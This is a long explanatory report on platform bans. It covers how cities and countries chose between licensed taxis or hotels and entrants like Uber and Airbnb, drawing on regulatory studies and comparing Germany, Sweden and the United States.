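# Platform bans: how governments chose between incumbent workers and algorithmic entrants, and what this predicts for AI

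## Licensed taxis, platforms and the forms a ban can take

Platform bans are laws, court orders and licence refusals that keep companies such as Uber and Airbnb out of markets that licensed taxis and hotels already serve. Uber runs a ride-hailing platform, an app that connects passengers with drivers and sets the fare. Airbnb runs a website for short-term rentals, homes that people let to visitors by the night. Both are algorithmic entrants, new competitors whose software matches customers with suppliers and often sets the price. The incumbents are the existing taxi drivers, owners of taxi licences and hotels.

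From about 2012, governments in most parts of the world had to choose between licensed taxis and platforms. Some banned the platforms, some rewrote the law to let them in, and many banned them but later let them back. Governments now face a similar choice over robotaxis (driverless taxis), and may face it in other occupations as AI takes on more of the work. Most of the platform cases are old enough to have an outcome.

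### Taxi licences before the apps

Carriages for hire appeared on the streets of London and Paris in the seventeenth century. They soon fell into two legal classes: taxis, which could pick up passengers in the street without a booking, and private-hire vehicles, which could carry only people who had booked ahead at an agreed price. The International Transport Forum, a think tank at the OECD, traces this history in a 2016 report on ride apps. A board of corporate members paid for the report, and Uber took part in the work. That is a reason for caution about its advice to loosen entry controls, but hardly about its account of the old rules.

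Street hailing attracted most of the regulation. Someone who waves down a cab cannot shop around and does not know when the next one will come, so the driver can overcharge if fares are not fixed. *Modernising taxi pricing policy in Europe* (2025), a paper by the consultancy Steer, lists the usual European rules: metered fares with little or no flexibility, caps on the number of licences, limits on where a taxi may work, and entry requirements such as knowledge tests for drivers. The cap is the hardest of these to justify as a benefit to passengers. The International Transport Forum's *(De)Regulation of the Taxi Industry*, from a 2007 round table, found little evidence that restricting entry made better use of the cabs on the road. It suggested there could even be a case for subsidising entry, since more cabs mean shorter waits.

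Over time, New York's cap on taxi licences turned them into investments worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2014 Taxicab Fact Book* (2014) counted 13,437 of these licences, known as medallions. The commission set the fare, and entry was closed, so anyone who wanted to run a yellow cab had to buy or lease an existing medallion. Its price came to reflect all the future income that the cap protected. Entry was open for pre-booked cars, and there were about 25,000 neighbourhood "liveries" and 10,000 "black cars" that worked mostly for corporate clients.

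Most yellow-cab drivers did not own a medallion. There were more than 50,000 drivers, according to the same fact book, so even if every medallion had belonged to a different driver, nearly three in four would have had none. Some drivers leased a cab from a fleet by the day or week. Others were buying their own car but leased the medallion from an agent, who managed it for its owner. Only individual owner-operators owned both the car and the medallion, and they had to drive at least 210 shifts a year.

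A lease cost up to about $140 for a twelve-hour shift, plus fuel, according to iNFOnews' *Facts and figures on New York's more than 13,000 yellow cabs*. The commission's hourly figures imply that the lease took about a quarter of a driver's average takings in the best hour of the week (Thursday at 10 p.m.) and about two-fifths in the worst (Wednesday at 3 a.m.). In San Francisco, a report for the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, found that many drivers paid excessive medallion fees or had to tip taxi-company staff heavily to get a shift.

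The owner of a taxi licence gains directly from a ban, because it keeps licences scarce. The effect on a driver who leases a licence is less clear. He pays the same for his shift whether or not passengers turn up, so competition from an app hurts him at once. But without a ban he can stop leasing and drive for the app, and a ban keeps his lease expensive by keeping licences scarce. A government that bans a platform in the name of taxi drivers may mostly be protecting the people who lease them their licences.

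### How a platform enters a city

Uber usually began within taxi law and introduced its unlicensed service later. Its first service, UberBlack, was a premium one whose drivers and cars already had private-hire licences, and its trips counted as pre-arranged because passengers booked them through the app. *E-Hail Regulation in Global Cities* (Joshi, Cowan and colleagues, 2019) dates these stages in Chicago and Toronto. In Chicago, UberBlack arrived in 2011 under the existing car-service rules. In 2013 UberX and its rival Lyft began offering rides with drivers who used their own cars and had no licence for the work, and in 2014 the city created a licence for such services. Toronto went through the same stages in 2012, 2014 and 2016, but it also asked a court to stop the unlicensed service and lost in 2015.

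Uber's cheap service threatened taxis, and most disputes about "banning Uber" concern it rather than the black cars. It needed to grow quickly because an app with few drivers has long waits, which drive passengers away, and drivers then leave too. To avoid this, Uber had to recruit drivers and attract riders faster than the market would unaided, and it used venture capital to cover the losses. Drapalova and Wegrich (2024), in *Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe*, describe Uber targeting large cities and tourist districts, recruiting drivers there, cutting prices below what incumbents could match, and ignoring local rules.

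Launching without permission was also a legal gamble. The International Transport Forum points out that a company could not be sure whether regulators would punish it, but could be quite sure of losing ground to a rival that moved first. Waiting for permission was therefore a poor strategy, even for a firm that would have preferred to operate legally. Moving quickly also helped politically, because officials find it much harder to remove a company that already has many regular riders.

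New York is the main exception among American cities because Uber and the apps that followed it had to use licensed drivers and vehicles from the start in 2011. The city could require this partly because it already had a suitable category, the black car. The Citizens Budget Commission's *Taxis, Taxes, and the MTA Funding Gap* recounts how decades of rule-making barred medallion cabs from using radios and created black cars for pre-booked corporate work. The city regulated the apps as black cars until it introduced a separate licence in June 2015. Because entry to the black-car trade was open, applying its rules to Uber did not limit the company's size.

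Airbnb's listings built up slowly as individual hosts added a spare room or a flat. Unlike Uber, it had no fleet to recruit and no launch day that anyone would notice. Drapalova and Wegrich note that most cities had rules for long-term letting but none for short stays, so Airbnb met a much larger gap in the law than Uber did. It also faced no group like the taxi drivers at a rank, who could see their new competitors on the street. Cities tended to act only once the effect on housing had become obvious.

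### What a government can do

Drapalova and Wegrich sort European cities' responses into bans, enforcement of existing rules, new rules and laissez-faire. A fifth category is necessary for rules that leave a service lawful but make it pointless to run.

| Response | Meaning | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal ban | A law, court order or licence refusal makes the service unlawful | Hungary banned Uber nationally, so no Hungarian city could admit it | Drapalova and Wegrich |
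| De facto ban | The service stays lawful, but a rule makes it unprofitable or impractical | Barcelona made ride-hailing cars wait 15 minutes before picking up a new customer | Drapalova and Wegrich |
| Enforcement of existing rules | Officials hold the entrant to the law that binds incumbents | Dublin required Uber to meet the same rules as taxi drivers | Drapalova and Wegrich |
| New rules | The government writes a legal category for the entrant | Chicago created a licence for ride-hailing companies in 2014 | Joshi and colleagues |
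| Inaction | The entrant operates and nobody stops it | Prague sent Uber's management a formal letter and did no more | Drapalova and Wegrich |

New rules were the most common response in Europe in 2019 and formal bans the least common, but these categories are not clear-cut. Enforcing an old rule can amount to a ban. If drivers need a taxi licence and the city has stopped issuing them, a driver with a private car cannot legally enter the market. New rules can open or close a market, and Drapalova and Wegrich acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish between the two. They also cannot tell whether an inactive city was unable to act or saw no problem.

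De facto bans are the easiest to miss because each clause tends to have a respectable purpose. France's Thévenoud law of 2014 came close to one. According to the International Transport Forum, the law and its decrees required private-hire cars to be at least 4.5 metres long with an 88-kilowatt engine, officially for comfort, which excluded the small cars most common on French roads. New drivers needed 250 hours of training, which cost around €5,000. Between trips, drivers had to return to base or to an underground car park, where phone reception is poor. Companies also could not show customers where the free cars were, a core function of ride-hailing apps. Platforms went on operating in France with licensed professional drivers, so the law was a severe restriction but not quite a ban.

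### Why incumbents might win, and why platforms might

A standard theory of why taxi caps existed comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that every occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. Entry control suits an industry better than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it.

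Stigler argued that most voters put up with this because each loses only a little from each of many privileges and so won't spend time learning about any of them, while the industry that holds a privilege will work hard to unseat a politician who threatens it. The economist Mancur Olson had explained in the 1960s why small groups find it easier to organise. Everyone in a group benefits from a political victory whether or not they helped to win it, so members are tempted to leave the effort to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake overcomes that temptation more easily than a large one. New York had some 13,000 medallions and 600,000 taxi passengers a day. Removing the cap could cost a medallion owner a fortune, while a passenger stood to save a few dollars.

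Stigler's best evidence comes from an earlier fight over transport. When lorries began to take freight from the railways, American states limited their weight. In Texas and Louisiana, lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only half the load of those that served a single station. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where rail journeys were too long for lorries to compete well, and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. His test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, which he admitted were "not robust".

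The theory also does a poor job of explaining how regulation begins and ends, as noted in an essay on Stigler's legacy in ProMarket (2021). Uber's arrival was such a case, because the taxi industry was already protected and the question was whether that protection would survive.

Stigler said that opponents could defeat an incumbent if they found it feasible and worthwhile to act together. Vets, for instance, obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers were a well-defined group of customers with a reason to resist it. Stigler also expected weak preferences to count for more if it became easier for citizens to inform themselves and express their wishes. Taxi passengers had no easy way to make their wishes known until Uber added a button to its app that let riders object to a proposed rule in a second or two.

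In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2019) develop a theory of platform power, the political influence a company has because many voters use its service and would resent losing it. This differs from lobbying and donations, and from the older threat that a business will take its investment elsewhere. Politicians hold back from restricting the company because they expect their own constituents to object, often without the company having to ask.

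The limits of platform power make the theory testable. A company needs scale to have this power, so it should be weak in its first months in a city. It should also have less influence over judges and independent regulators, who do not depend on riders' votes. Platform power also depends on people thinking as consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions shifted the argument to tax evasion by Uber drivers. The largest union, 3F, paid for comic videos about one "Poul Uberman", whose job undermined the welfare state that his own relatives relied on. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Culpepper and Thelen credit the campaign with getting the public to think as taxpayers rather than riders. However, they describe their article as mainly conceptual, and they chose its cases as illustrations that fit the theory.

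For the first weeks after an app arrives, the two theories predict much the same thing, that organised incumbents will face a company with few supporters. As ridership grows, a compact and well-funded taxi lobby should keep winning if Olson and Stigler are right, whereas Culpepper and Thelen's theory predicts that a ban will become steadily harder to impose if elected politicians have not imposed it early.

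Airbnb does not fit this contest, because its opponents were mostly tenants, neighbours and hotels. In New York they included hotel unions, hotel owners, affordable-housing campaigners and pensioners, groups that seldom agree. Tenants and neighbours are a large, scattered group, which Olson would expect to lose. But they can vote in city elections, which most of Airbnb's guests cannot. Fights over short-term rentals therefore test whether a broad local coalition can beat a company whose customers mostly live elsewhere and whose only sizeable local constituency is its hosts.

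Culpepper and Thelen expect mayors to be harder on Airbnb than on Uber for this reason, and they cite New York, San Francisco, Berlin and other cities in support. Drapalova and Wegrich classified the policies of 99 European cities and found that Uber faced more bans and more enforcement than Airbnb in 2019. They suggest that Uber had a clear opponent in the taxi trade, and that Airbnb hosts, who own property, may have more influence over city governments than the migrants who drive for Uber.

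## How often governments banned, enforced old rules or wrote new ones

Formal bans were rare in Europe, and most large American cities approved ride-hailing within a few years of its arrival. Three studies measured government responses across many places in Europe, the United States and Latin America. Each measured something different, so their figures cannot be combined into a world total.

### Few bans in Europe, and a swing towards enforcement

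Drapalova and Wegrich recorded how 99 cities in 21 countries treated Uber and Airbnb in 2019 and 2022. Their team read ordinances, court rulings, newspapers and the companies' guidance to drivers and hosts, then classified each city's response to each company. This produced 198 cases in 2019 and 194 in 2022, when a few were missing.

In 2019, 104 of the 198 cases (53%) had brought new rules, 40 the enforcement of old ones and 11 a ban. In the other 43 the city had done nothing. By 2022 enforcement had risen to 51% of cases and bans to 7%, while new rules had fallen to 29%. The study's percentages translate into these numbers of cities:

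| Response | Uber 2019 | Uber 2022 | Airbnb 2019 | Airbnb 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | 49 | 15 | 55 | 42 |
| Enforcement of existing rules | 19 | 60 | 21 | 39 |
| Formal ban | 11 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Inaction | 20 | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| Total | 99 | 98 | 99 | 96 |

Bans rose by only three cases, one against Uber and two against Airbnb. Enforcement against Uber tripled. Drapalova and Wegrich take this as a sign that cities were gaining power over the platforms. If so, the cities seldom used that power to remove Uber, which operated in 66 of them in 2019 and 64 in 2022. Uber mostly stayed and adapted to local law.

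Some of the swing may only reflect the passage of time. A ride-hailing law passed in 2018 was a new rule in 2019 but an existing one by 2022, so a city that applied it could have moved from one row of the table to another without changing its policy.

Two snapshots also miss temporary bans that were not in force on either date. In Germany a court temporarily banned Uber, and a later law allowed ride-hailing on condition that drivers return to base after dropping off a passenger, so a count made after that law would not include the ban. At least 11% of cities had therefore banned Uber at some point by 2019, since that share had a ban in force that year. Cities without a ban did not always have Uber either. It was missing from 33 cities in 2019, three times as many as had banned it. Existing rules may have kept it out of some of these, and others may have been too small to interest it.

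The cities are not independent of one another either. Forty of the 99 are in Spain or France, and outside Spain and Italy national law mostly determines how a city treats ride-hailing, so France's 18 cities are close to one decision counted 18 times. Drapalova and Wegrich also coded the 21 countries, which gives 42 observations over the two years. For Uber, countries enforced existing rules in 23 of these, wrote new ones in 10, did nothing in 6 and banned it in 3. No country banned Airbnb. Bans are rare in both the city and country counts, but enforcement looks more typical of Europe in the country count than in the 2019 city count.

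New rules, the largest category in 2019, include some that loosened regulation and some that tightened it. Portugal's 2018 law relaxed its taxi rules and let Uber operate legally, while Barcelona wrote a new rule to cap the number of Uber cars. Drapalova and Wegrich argue that most such changes let platforms operate legally, but they base this on other research, and some of the main evidence is American.

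### American cities and the theory of capture

Regulators approved ride-hailing companies in 31 of the 40 largest American cities (77.5%), according to *Uber Über regulation* (Tzur, 2019). They rarely used harsh enforcement, even against companies operating illegally.

Stigler argued that regulators serve the industry they regulate. In its simple form, this capture theory predicts that they would instead have used the taxi laws to keep the newcomers out. The American taxi trade looked well placed to demand this. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law group, reviewed 44 large cities and found that all of them regulated taxis tightly. In the average city, three firms controlled about 60% of the taxis. Olson and Stigler expected a few firms with a lot to lose and long experience of the regulator to organise and win.

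Tzur found that established interest groups "somewhat limited" how far cities accepted the platforms. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, suspects regulatory capture in New York State, where large cities and counties could opt out of the law that legalised ride-hailing. A 2017 poll found at least 72% support for the apps in every region of the state, yet some local governments were hostile. But the think tank's examples are mild. Westchester County came close to banning the apps but didn't, and taxi companies in Nassau County lobbied hard for a ban but didn't get one.

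Tzur attributes the result to the platforms, which did the organising that Olson expected riders to leave to one another. They told riders what was at stake, made it easy to complain and kept much of the benefit of the campaign. A large, scattered group could then put pressure on officials almost as a small one would.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, give the riders less credit. They call the American pattern "challenger capture", in which Uber disregarded the taxi rules and then obtained separate rules for itself, leaving both sets in force. In their account, riders and drivers had no independent power and depended on whichever company spoke for them at the time. Drivers gained less than riders did, and lawsuits over drivers' complaints had not succeeded by 2018.

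Tzur's count is therefore good evidence that incumbents did not generally capture regulators. It is weaker evidence against a broader version of Stigler's theory, in which regulators give way to the best-organised business, old or new. Uber was both well funded and popular, and a count of approvals cannot separate the effect of its lobbying from the effect of officials' fear of its riders. Only particular cases can separate the two, such as a city where Uber lobbied hard before it had many users.

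Tzur's article first appeared in September 2017, so the figure describes the platforms' early years. It also covers the largest cities, which were the markets the companies most wanted, and smaller towns may have responded differently. Nine of the 40 cities had not approved the companies. One possible reason is how easily voters could remove the officials in charge, but this needs a separate test.

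### Latin America, where many governments did not decide

In *The Battle for TNCs in Latin America*, Sáenz Leandro built an index of how much governments regulated ride-hailing platforms, which regulators often call transportation network companies, or TNCs. He gathered 21 laws, decrees and other policies that nine countries adopted between 2015 and 2023. Where the rules were local, he used the first city or province to regulate, so São Paulo stands for Brazil and the province of Mendoza for Argentina.

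He then checked the policies against a list of items, such as vehicle inspections or limits on working hours, and scored each item 1 if it was present and 0 if not. The items fall under five weighted headings: consumer protection and safety (30%), labour (25%), market access (20%), tax and public goods (15%), and data and algorithms (10%). A country with every item would score 1 overall.

A cluster analysis, which groups countries with similar scores, produced three groups. Chile (0.72), Argentina (0.66) and Brazil (0.63) regulated most. Uruguay (0.43), Mexico (0.36) and Bolivia (0.32) were in the middle, and Panama (0.26), the Dominican Republic (0.19) and Ecuador (0.08) regulated least. Chile ranked first because it scored 1 out of 1 on labour law, where no other country scored above 0.2 and five scored 0.

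The index does not show whom the rules favoured, because a cap on vehicles and a simple registration scheme open to anyone both raise a country's market-access score. Sáenz Leandro nevertheless reads Argentina's full marks for market access as "greater ease of entry" and Ecuador's low mark as a sign of tighter restrictions, although he calls Ecuador lenient overall. The scores make more sense as a measure of how many subjects the rules cover. One province or city is also weak evidence about a federal country, since at least ten Mexican states or cities and eighteen Brazilian ones had rules of their own. The labour scores are also dated. Observacom's *Uruguay, Chile, and Mexico require ride-hailing apps to make their algorithms transparent* describes recent labour laws in all three countries, including Mexico, which scored zero for labour in the index.

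Uber operated in 16 Latin American countries at the end of 2023, but the index covers only the nine that had regulated ride-hailing in some way. Uber was therefore running without any such rules in at least seven countries, including Colombia and Costa Rica. Sáenz Leandro's comparison of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica describes a "De Facto Deregulation Trap", in which political stalemate and divided institutions leave the platforms' legal position unsettled indefinitely. Some governments in the region have charged value-added tax on rides while publicly calling the service illegal, which makes it hard to say whether they have banned it.

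Taxi drivers do not seem to have gained much from this indecision. Some of the nine specialists Sáenz Leandro interviewed thought that taxi unions, though historically powerful, had little effect on policy. Platforms also weakened the opposition by bringing taxis into their own apps. These are the opinions of a small group, but they fit Tzur's finding better than they fit the simple capture theory.

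### Asia, Africa and the years since 2022

New rules could still be restrictive, as they were in China. In 2016 the central government required licences for the ride-hailing company, the driver and the car. A number of local governments then attached strict conditions to those licences (Huang, Yin and Zhou 2017). Twenty cities had their own rules by the start of November 2016, according to ChinaTravelNews' *China's car-hailing rules come into effect* (2016). Beijing and Shanghai required drivers to have local number plates and local *hukou*, the official registration that ties a Chinese citizen to a home district.

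Many drivers in both cities were migrants from elsewhere. Fortune (2016) reported that DiDi, the largest Chinese platform, said the rules could remove nearly 80% of its vehicles in Shanghai, though the company had a strong incentive to make the number sound alarming. A researcher using the European categories would still classify Shanghai, like Portugal, as having written new rules.

The nearest thing to a comparison of outcomes in China covers only four cities, too few to show what was usual there. HKUST IEMS (2020), a research institute in Hong Kong, graded the rules in Xi'an, Chengdu, Beijing and Guangzhou as strict, moderate or loose, and found that Xi'an's strict rules clashed with the city's own aims for traffic and innovation. We found no count of outcomes for Africa or for Asia as a whole, so the frequency of platform bans is unknown for most of the world's population.

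No count of bans has turned up for the years after 2022 either. The closest substitute is the *Sharing Economy Index 2025* (Panzaru and Aun, 2025) from the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that favours light regulation. It ranks 65 cities by how friendly they are to ride-hailing, flat-sharing, electric scooters, rapid delivery and other services. None of the cities is African and only a handful are in Asia.

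A city's place in the ranking can change for reasons unrelated to regulation. Belgrade fell from fourth to ninth because it lacked very fast delivery apps. The individual entries are more useful than the ranks, and several suggest that European cities kept tightening their rules. Essen, for example, set a minimum ride-hailing fare tied to the taxi fare, which Panzaru and Aun attribute to pressure from a narrow interest group. If they are right, incumbents who failed to keep a platform out may still win protection from its prices.

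### How famous cases mislead

Most of what researchers know about platform bans comes from studies of one city or a few, seldom chosen at random. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, compared New York, Madrid and Berlin. Thelen compared the United States, Germany and Sweden. Von Briel and Dolnicar (2021), in *The evolution of Airbnb regulations*, followed ten destinations, including Amsterdam, Barcelona and Tokyo, which they acknowledged were "not a representative subset". They chose places that were popular with tourists and most affected by Airbnb, and these places had to respond in some way. By contrast, nearly a quarter of cities in the European sample were still leaving Airbnb alone in 2019.

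Disputes become famous because of strikes, lawsuits or a company leaving in protest. Councils that quietly issue permits get little attention, and those that do nothing get even less. The well-known cases therefore make bans seem more common than they were.

The same habit can distort beliefs about causes. Suppose taxi drivers protest in 40 of 100 cities, and ten cities ban Uber, eight of them after protests. Protests were then followed by a ban in only 20% of cases (eight of 40). Someone who studies only the bans will miss the 32 cities where drivers protested and got no ban. They will find protests behind 80% of the bans and may conclude that protest usually works. Protest may still matter in this invented example, since only 3% of the cities without protests (two of 60) banned Uber.

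Large counts have the opposite weakness. They record outcomes, which can hardly show how platforms gain power or how opponents defeat them, and Drapalova and Wegrich say they did not observe these processes. Case studies are needed for that, and they are most informative when they compare a place that imposed a ban with a similar place that did not. The Czech Republic had no national restrictions on Uber, yet Brno banned the company within days of its launch, while Prague let it operate. Since national law was the same in both cities, the explanation has to be local.

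## How taxi associations won early: Germany and Sweden compared with the United States

Taxi firms opposed Uber in Germany, Sweden and the United States, with three different results. A German court banned Uber's cheap service within a year of its launch. Sweden required Uber to follow its licensing and tax laws but also began changing its taxi rules to suit apps. Most large American cities wrote new rules that Uber could accept. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) attributes the different results to the issue that Uber raised in each country.

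Thelen objects to the alternative explanation, that the result depended on the strength of the taxi lobby, because what taxi firms wanted and the problems Uber posed varied from place to place. In Stockholm, the head of marketing at the oldest taxi company welcomed Uber because it would push the industry towards new technology. The app also broke different rules in different places. The main complaint in Germany was that unlicensed drivers competed unfairly, while in Sweden it was that drivers did not pay their taxes.

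Each complaint attracted different allies. A tax agency has little reason to join a dispute about taxi permits but a strong reason to join one about undeclared income. The complaint also affected whether members of the public judged Uber as passengers, as taxpayers or as people who expect companies to obey the law. In Thelen's account, the resulting coalition determined what the government did.

### What the newspapers show

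Thelen collected articles about Uber from large newspapers in each country, published between the company's launch there and June 2016. She excluded those about its finances or its dealings abroad, leaving 631, of which 358 came from three American papers, 184 from seven German ones and 89 from seven Swedish ones. For each article she recorded which regulatory issues came up, which groups took part and where the dispute was happening. She also interviewed civil servants, trade associations, unions and drivers.

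The figures below show the share of each country's articles that mention each actor. A dash means the actor was not among the five most common.

| Actor | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi industry | 23% | 58% | 20% |
| City governments | 28% | 11% | – |
| State governments | 12% | – | – |
| National government | – | 11% | 36% |
| Tax authorities | – | – | 28% |
| Public transport authorities | 14% | 8% | 19% |
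| Unions | 15% | 4% | 8% |

Articles in all three countries discussed competition, but their tone differed. German articles mostly described Uber as bringing ruinous competition to a market that worked well, whereas some American ones welcomed competition in a market with poor service. Passenger safety came up more in American articles, but many of those that raised it argued that Uber made people safer, for instance by reducing drunk driving.

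These counts measure news coverage rather than influence. American unions appeared nearly twice as often as Swedish ones but achieved much less. A lawsuit also generates articles about whoever brought it, so the German taxi industry's 58% may partly reflect its decision to sue. The Swedish sample is small, so 28% of it is only about 25 articles. The counts do support Thelen's claim that the disputes were about different things, but her explanation of the outcomes rests on the history of each case.

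### Germany: into court within weeks

Uber opened in Berlin in January 2013 with limousines, which caused little trouble. By April 2014 it had added UberPop, in which private individuals drove passengers in their own cars. German law allowed this without a licence only if the fare did not exceed the running cost of the trip, according to DW's *Uber ban lifted by German court* (2014). Uber argued that it only connected drivers with passengers and that taxi law did not apply to it.

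The first attempts to stop Uber in Germany were local. On 17 April 2014 a Berlin taxi operator won an injunction against Uber's taxi-like service in the city (Deutscher AnwaltSpiegel, 2014). Hamburg's taxi regulator issued an order against UberPop in July (Taxi Times, *Hamburg prohibits UberPOP, judges overturn decision*, 2014). A month later the city's administrative court cancelled the order because the wrong authority had issued it, according to Uber's announcement (PR Newswire, *Administrative Court Makes the Streets of Hamburg Available for Innovative Transportation Network*, 2014). Neither case stopped the company from expanding to other cities.

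Taxi Deutschland, a national network of taxi dispatchers, then sued Uber for unfair competition in Frankfurt. On 25 August the regional court there forbade Uber to arrange rides with drivers who had no permit, unless passengers paid no more than the cost of the trip. *Steuerrechtliche Aspekte von Uber* (Behrens, Lay and colleagues, 2014), a set of parliamentary questions from the Left party, quotes the order. The order applied across Germany because Taxi Deutschland was a nationwide network, according to *German court hits Uber with temporary nationwide ban* (Smith, 2014). If they defied it, Uber faced fines of up to €250,000 and its German directors faced up to six months in jail.

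The order lasted only three weeks. On 16 September the same court lifted it, although the judge still thought the case against Uber was sound. BridgehouseLaw's *Uber's International Expansion* (2014) explains that this kind of injunction is for urgent cases, and Taxi Deutschland had waited too long to file. Thelen leaves out this episode, going straight from the September injunction to the final ruling. The late filing complicates her account of a "swift and coordinated" response, as do the six months that UberPop then ran without a nationwide ban.

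On 18 March 2015, the Frankfurt court issued its full ruling, which banned UberPop throughout Germany and set a fine of €250,000 for each violation (Fortune, *German court places nationwide ban on UberPOP*, 2015). When Uber's lawyers repeated that the company was only an exchange, one judge replied that it should then advertise its rides as free. A higher court rejected Uber's appeal in June 2016 (Fortune, *German Court Upholds Ban Over Uber's Unlicensed Taxi Services*, 2016). Neither ruling covered Uber's limousine service or its app for hailing ordinary taxis.

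UberPop could therefore operate for most of its first year, but it did not take off. Thelen attributes this to a shortage of drivers. Taxi companies set up sting operations to catch drivers, who then faced large fines. In September 2014 the Frankfurt court also issued an injunction against one driver, again with a maximum fine of €250,000. According to Taxi Times, a board member of the local taxi association had brought that case. Uber promised to "look after" drivers who were fined, but they were still risking a lot for some extra income.

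Uber had few drivers, so passengers waited a long time even in Munich, and the company never achieved the growth it relied on elsewhere. It was in only five German cities when the ban came, according to DW's *Uber banned in Germany* (2015). Afterwards it cut UberPop's price to 35 cents a kilometre to qualify for the exemption for rides at cost, and most of the remaining drivers lost interest.

Going to court gave the taxi firms two advantages. They could sue Uber themselves, without persuading a mayor or winning a vote. The judges also had to decide whether the drivers held permits, so cheaper fares and shorter waits were irrelevant. Uber's riders, who might have swayed a city council, had no part in the case.

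German politicians mostly took the taxi firms' side. The transport minister, a conservative, and the labour minister, a Social Democrat, both criticised Uber. The taxi trade had three national associations to make its case, and the oldest also represented public transport companies, which helped taxi firms present themselves as part of a public service. The head of the federal competition authority was more welcoming and suggested the taxi market might need some reform, but the authority had no say in the Frankfurt case.

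### Sweden: a coalition about tax

Swedish taxi firms had no cap on licences to defend. On 1 July 1990 Sweden abolished limits on the number of taxis, let firms set their own fares and stopped requiring drivers to belong to a restricted consortium. Since then, companies that own a taxi brand have passed customers to smaller firms that own the cars, for a monthly fee per car and a share of each fare. Uber did much the same, and a civil servant told Thelen that officially it was "just another operator". Many licensed drivers switched to Uber because it charged no monthly fee and took 20% of each fare instead of 35%.

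Uber ran into trouble in Sweden over the taximeter, which the tax authorities used to track drivers' earnings. Most drivers had been employed by taxi companies that withheld their tax. Uber passengers' payments went to the company's European headquarters in the Netherlands, which sent 80% back to the driver, and the Swedish tax agency received no record. Uber's cars still needed meters, but drivers typically set them to the minimum fixed fare of 90 kronor, however long the trip was.

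Swedish taxi companies complained that tax evasion kept Uber's prices low, and the tax agency wanted the data it was missing. Unions joined them because taxes fund most of the country's welfare state, and people are entitled to most benefits whether or not they have an employer. The unions also objected to what they called fake self-employment, but the drivers' union representative told Thelen that "Uber is here to stay" and that the big issue was who would pay the taxes.

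Undercover operations then exposed evasion by Uber drivers. When 21 of them were convicted, the Social Democratic infrastructure minister said the cases were above all about the Swedish model of taxes, social contributions and decent pay. The centre-right Moderates had been friendlier to the company, but by April 2016 they were suggesting Uber might have to take responsibility for systematic abuse by UberPop drivers. The company closed UberPop in May and continued with licensed drivers.

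The state also changed its rules, first passing a stopgap law that made all drivers report regularly to have their meters read. In late 2016, a government commission proposed replacing the compulsory meter with equipment that could take data from an app and pass it to the authorities, though drivers would still need a taxi licence. By 2018 the government was preparing a law along these lines.

A compromise was possible because the coalition mainly wanted Uber's drivers to pay tax, and the app already recorded every fare. In Germany the taxi firms objected to the unlicensed drivers themselves, so no reporting system would have satisfied them.

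Denmark fits Thelen's argument less well. Its welfare state is similar to Sweden's, and tax was the main issue there too, but the result was much worse for Uber. A 2017 law required meters, video surveillance and seat sensors in every taxi, and Uber left, even though the same law removed the cap on taxi numbers. So the main issue in a dispute may explain who joined the coalition better than what the coalition won.

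The Danish union 3F also told Thelen that it objected to Uber's employment practices but thought the tax issue would rally more people. Its representatives compared this strategy to convicting Al Capone of tax evasion. If campaigners can choose their issue, a country's institutions do not fully determine which one they pick, although they affect which choices will work.

### The United States: one city at a time

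American taxi companies were often as well organised and well connected as German ones, but only locally. Cities, and in some cases states, wrote the taxi rules, so a victory in one city did not help taxi firms in another. The United States had no national taxi law for a group like Taxi Deutschland to enforce. Uber could also point to places that already had the service, and politicians did not want their city to look hostile to technology. Philadelphia, Las Vegas and Austin all resisted at first, but Uber was operating in all three by 2017.

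American taxi firms also lacked the allies that taxi firms had in Europe. German transport authorities sided with the taxi trade, whereas transit agencies in Atlanta, Dallas and St. Petersburg, Florida, formed partnerships with Uber. St. Petersburg's agency paid half the fare, up to $3, for rides to and from its stations. Neither main party supported the taxi firms. Thelen cites a finding from *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that most bills on Uber won more than 70% support among both Republicans and Democrats. Uber also organised its riders to lobby officials in states as different as Oregon, Illinois and Virginia.

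Unions cared about Uber mainly because American workers get most of their benefits through their employer. Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, whom unions have no legal right to represent. Contractors who bargain together over pay can face charges of price-fixing, because the law treats each as a separate business. In 2015 Seattle's council voted 9–0 to let Uber drivers unionise, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also sided with Uber, and the city's effort failed, according to Data & Society, a research institute.

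American drivers and their lawyers went to court, as German taxi firms did, but gained little. Uber kept running during their cases and added riders each year. The German cases put Uber drivers at risk of fines almost from the start. Court action seems to help a platform's opponents if it makes the service harder to run before the final judgment, and otherwise to help the platform.

### The explanations that Thelen rejects

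The strictness of existing taxi regulation does not explain where Uber had an easier time. Germany and the United States both had strict taxi rules but responded to Uber in nearly opposite ways. Sweden had looser rules than most American cities before Uber arrived and stricter ones afterwards. Good public transport does not explain the pattern either, because it did not keep Uber out of Stockholm or New York.

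Thelen also considers a well-known theory that divides rich countries into liberal market economies, such as the United States, and coordinated ones, where business associations and unions have a larger role. Under this theory, coordinated economies should resist Uber more. Germany and Sweden are both coordinated, but Germany shut Uber down and Sweden adjusted its rules. Party politics explains little, since the main parties largely agreed in each of the three countries.

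The electoral system is another possible explanation. Where each district elects a single winner, politicians may pay more attention to consumers, because they need the support of the average voter. Under proportional representation, in which a party's seats match its share of the vote, they are freer to ally with organised producers. Thelen again replies that Germany and Sweden both use proportional systems but responded differently from each other.

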